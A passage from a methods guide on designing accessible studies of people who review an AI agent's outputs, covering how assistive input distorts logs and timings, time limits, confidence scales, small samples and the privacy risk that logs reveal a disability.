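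Switches and voice control change the log in similar ways. A switch is a button or sensor for people who have difficulty using a keyboard or mouse. WICG, a community group that develops proposals for web standards, says that assistive technology handles such input itself and passes on only the resulting action. Someone who says "click approve" can therefore produce a click with no cursor movement before it. Some switch users wait while software highlights each control in turn, then press the switch when the one they want is highlighted. If each control stays highlighted for one second, reaching the 26th takes 25 seconds but only one press.

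Researchers may discard such records by mistake, for example by assuming that a session with clicks but no cursor movement came from a bot. In the study by Bigham and colleagues, blind participants used or simulated a mouse on 26% of the pages they visited, but averaged 0.43 mouse movements per page, compared with 8.92 for sighted participants. A rule that excluded sessions with too little cursor movement would have removed many of the people the researchers wanted to study.

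### Correcting the times and logs

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by logging what happened in the task instead of which keys or buttons people pressed. The interface can record "evidence opened" or "payment rejected" in the same way for a mouse click, a key press or a spoken command. This doesn't work for evidence already on the screen, because a screen reader can read it without opening anything. Putting the evidence behind a button would create an event to log but also add a step to the task.

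Researchers can get a more detailed record with the user's help. For *Micro-Behavioral Analysis of Online Shopping Patterns for Blind Users*, Prakash, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built an NVDA add-on that recorded the text the screen reader spoke. This record is better evidence of what reached the person than a focus log, though people can stop listening while the speech continues. The add-on also collects far more private information.

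Researchers can make times more comparable by measuring how long each person takes to operate the interface and subtracting that from their total time. They could measure this in practice trials by telling participants which button to press, so they have nothing to judge. If a keyboard user takes seven seconds in practice and 17 seconds for a real approval, that leaves ten seconds for checking.

Subtracting navigation time works less well when people check while they navigate. Suppose a screen-reader user takes 32 seconds to reach the button in a practice trial and 40 seconds in a real one. Subtraction leaves eight seconds for checking, but this could be too low because the person may have heard the amount and the account number on the way. Kieras notes that experienced users can think and act at the same time. Studies should therefore report the original times alongside the corrected ones.

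Comparing people with their own usual times avoids some of these difficulties, but familiarity with the interface can distort the baseline. Prakash and colleagues logged 25 blind people's use of shopping websites over three months and found that they spent an average of 3.5 minutes on familiar pages and 10.9 minutes on unfamiliar ones. If a company set an overseer's baseline during their first week, the overseer might later seem careless because they had learned the layout. A redesign could then slow them down and make them seem careful again. The company should therefore start the fixed baseline period only once people have learned the interface, and repeat it after any major change to the interface or the person's equipment.

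Participants can also explain their own logs. In the shopping study, 17 people said they preferred to return to the top of the page when they lost their place. A log would show them going over the same material twice, which could look like careful rereading. Prakash and colleagues described such patterns to the participants and asked what they had been trying to do.

The computer's own timing errors matter much less. *Realistic precision and accuracy of online experiment platforms, web browsers, and devices* (Anwyl-Irvine, Dalmaijer and colleagues, 2020) used a mechanical device to press keys on ordinary keyboards and compared the real times with those that online experiments recorded. The average delays were 71 to 87 milliseconds, according to *IDLaS-NL*, a paper on an online language-testing platform. *Mental chronometry in the pocket?* (Pronk, Wiers and colleagues, 2019) tested touchscreens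 as well as keyboards, and *The timing mega-study* gives their usual delay as 50 to 70 milliseconds. Even 87 milliseconds is less than 2% of the six-second difference between pointing and tabbing in the example.

A constant delay also cancels out when researchers compare one person's times on the same equipment. A delay that varies from trial to trial is worse because it can hide small differences. *The timing mega-study* notes that some of the errors Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues found reached hundreds of milliseconds. None of these figures includes the time a screen reader takes to speak or voice control takes to recognise a command.

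### Time limits and confidence scales

A time limit can make slow navigation look like a failure to notice an error. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues stopped each task after about eight minutes. In the category that mostly involved several programs, blind and low-vision participants averaged almost five minutes per task and completed 66% of the tasks. The limit may have lowered both figures by cutting off people who would have finished later. But it can't explain every failure, because one task required complex keyboard shortcuts that none of these participants knew.

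Prakash and colleagues set no time limit, and an oversight study could let participants extend its limit. But if an agent will send a payment in 30 seconds, it matters whether people can stop it by then. Researchers could use untimed trials to test whether people notice the error and timed trials to test whether they can stop the payment. If someone fails only in the timed trials, that would suggest they need more time or a quicker way to reach the stop button.

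Confidence scales can introduce a different error. Suppose a slider runs from 0% to 100%, starts at 50% and moves one point with each press of an arrow key. Reporting 90% confidence takes a keyboard user 40 presses, or about 11 seconds, while a mouse user can drag the slider there in one movement. Keyboard users might stop early to save effort, which would make them look less confident than they are.

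Typing a confidence rating of "90" takes two key presses once the person reaches the box. A short list of labelled choices also works if people can select one by keyboard and a screen reader announces both the question and the choice. Everyone in a study should get the same scale, or a difference in calibration might come from the form. Researchers who keep a slider should record only the final value, since a person may press an arrow key 40 times to enter one answer.

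### Recruiting and testing small groups

Online experiments can let people take part from home with equipment they have already set up. This matters because a laboratory can't easily reproduce the variety of assistive technology people use, as Bigham and colleagues point out. Their participants only had to change a browser setting, and just one had trouble doing so.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues instead had their blind and low-vision participants connect remotely to the research team's laptops. This protected the participants' files and gave everyone the same programs. Participants could adjust the assistive technology until they were comfortable and could spread the tasks over several sessions. Using a shared computer makes it easier to compare two interfaces, but participants' own equipment is better for studying how they normally work.

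The whole procedure has to be accessible, including the consent form, the practice trials and any attention checks. If a keyboard user can't submit the consent form, they will drop out before the study records any data, and the published results won't show the problem. Researchers can find such barriers by piloting the study with people who use the relevant equipment every day.

Groups will usually still be small. Prakash and colleagues say that studies of people with visual disabilities typically have between 8 and 20 participants. If four of eight screen-reader users catch an error, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 22% to 78%. A study this small could easily miss a large difference between screen-reader users and mouse users, so "no significant difference" would not mean that the interface worked equally well for both groups.

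If each person judged more outputs, researchers could better estimate how well those eight people perform, but they would learn little about other screen-reader users. Researchers should report individual results where they can do so without identifying anyone, because an average of 50% could mean that everyone caught half the errors or that half the participants caught every error and the rest caught none.

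Some people use more than one input method or assistive technology. Bigham and colleagues found that some blind participants used the mouse cursor when they couldn't reach something by keyboard. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' analysis of interactions left out a person who used both a magnifier and a screen reader. A study can avoid such exclusions by recording every method a person used in each session.

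### How a log can reveal a disability

Recording how people operate an interface allows fair comparisons, but it can also reveal a disability that someone has chosen not to disclose. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2023) tells designers of web technology not to let websites detect assistive technology without the user's consent, because a site could use this information to deny the user access. A WICG document warns that websites could also use it to track people or discriminate against them.

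Browsers therefore disguise some actions from assistive technology as ordinary clicks and key presses, but the disguise can fail. Craig (2021), in *AX*, a bug report for the browser engine WebKit, noted that these simulated key presses differed detectably from real ones. Long runs of Tab presses or clicks without cursor movement in a log may also reveal assistive technology, so removing the words "screen reader" from the data would not make it anonymous.

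The recorder that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues built checks every second whether a screen reader or magnifier is running. That is reasonable in a study of assistive technology whose participants have agreed, but an employer has much less reason to monitor everyone who approves an agent's requests this way. Employers can usually leave key presses out of their routine logs. The tracking that Amjad and colleagues found shows how navigation data can reach other companies, so employers should also keep outside analytics software off the approval screen.

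Participants can have some control over their records. Bigham and colleagues let participants inspect their browsing history and delete parts of it, and they deleted only three entries in total. Prakash and colleagues let participants turn the recording on and off. Such control could bias the results if people leave out their most difficult sessions, so a study should report how much data is missing.

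Reporting detection rates separately by input method can also expose individual employees. If a company has only one screen-reader user, publishing that group's rate reveals that person's performance. The company could avoid this by leaving small groups out of its staff reports and recruiting paid volunteers from outside to test whether the interface works.

### What an accessible study should record and report

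| Subject | Record | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Input method | Participants' own account of what they used in each session, without asking for a diagnosis | The number of people using each method, including combinations |
| Access | Whether each person could reach the evidence and the controls | Barriers, and errors whose evidence people couldn't reach |
| Detection | The verdict on every output, wrong or correct | Hits, misses and false alarms by input method, with intervals |
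| Time | Time to first verdict, and navigation time from practice trials | Original and corrected times, and how the researchers corrected them |
| Checking | Task events such as "evidence opened" | Which equipment the researchers tested the logging with |
| Time limits | Extensions and expired requests | Timed and untimed results separately |
| Confidence | The final answer on a scale that works by keyboard | The type of scale, its starting value, and confidence on missed errors |
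| Exclusions | The reason for discarding any session | The number discarded for each input method |
| Privacy | Consent, and only the data that the question requires | Who can see the data, when the researchers will delete it, and the smallest group they will publish |
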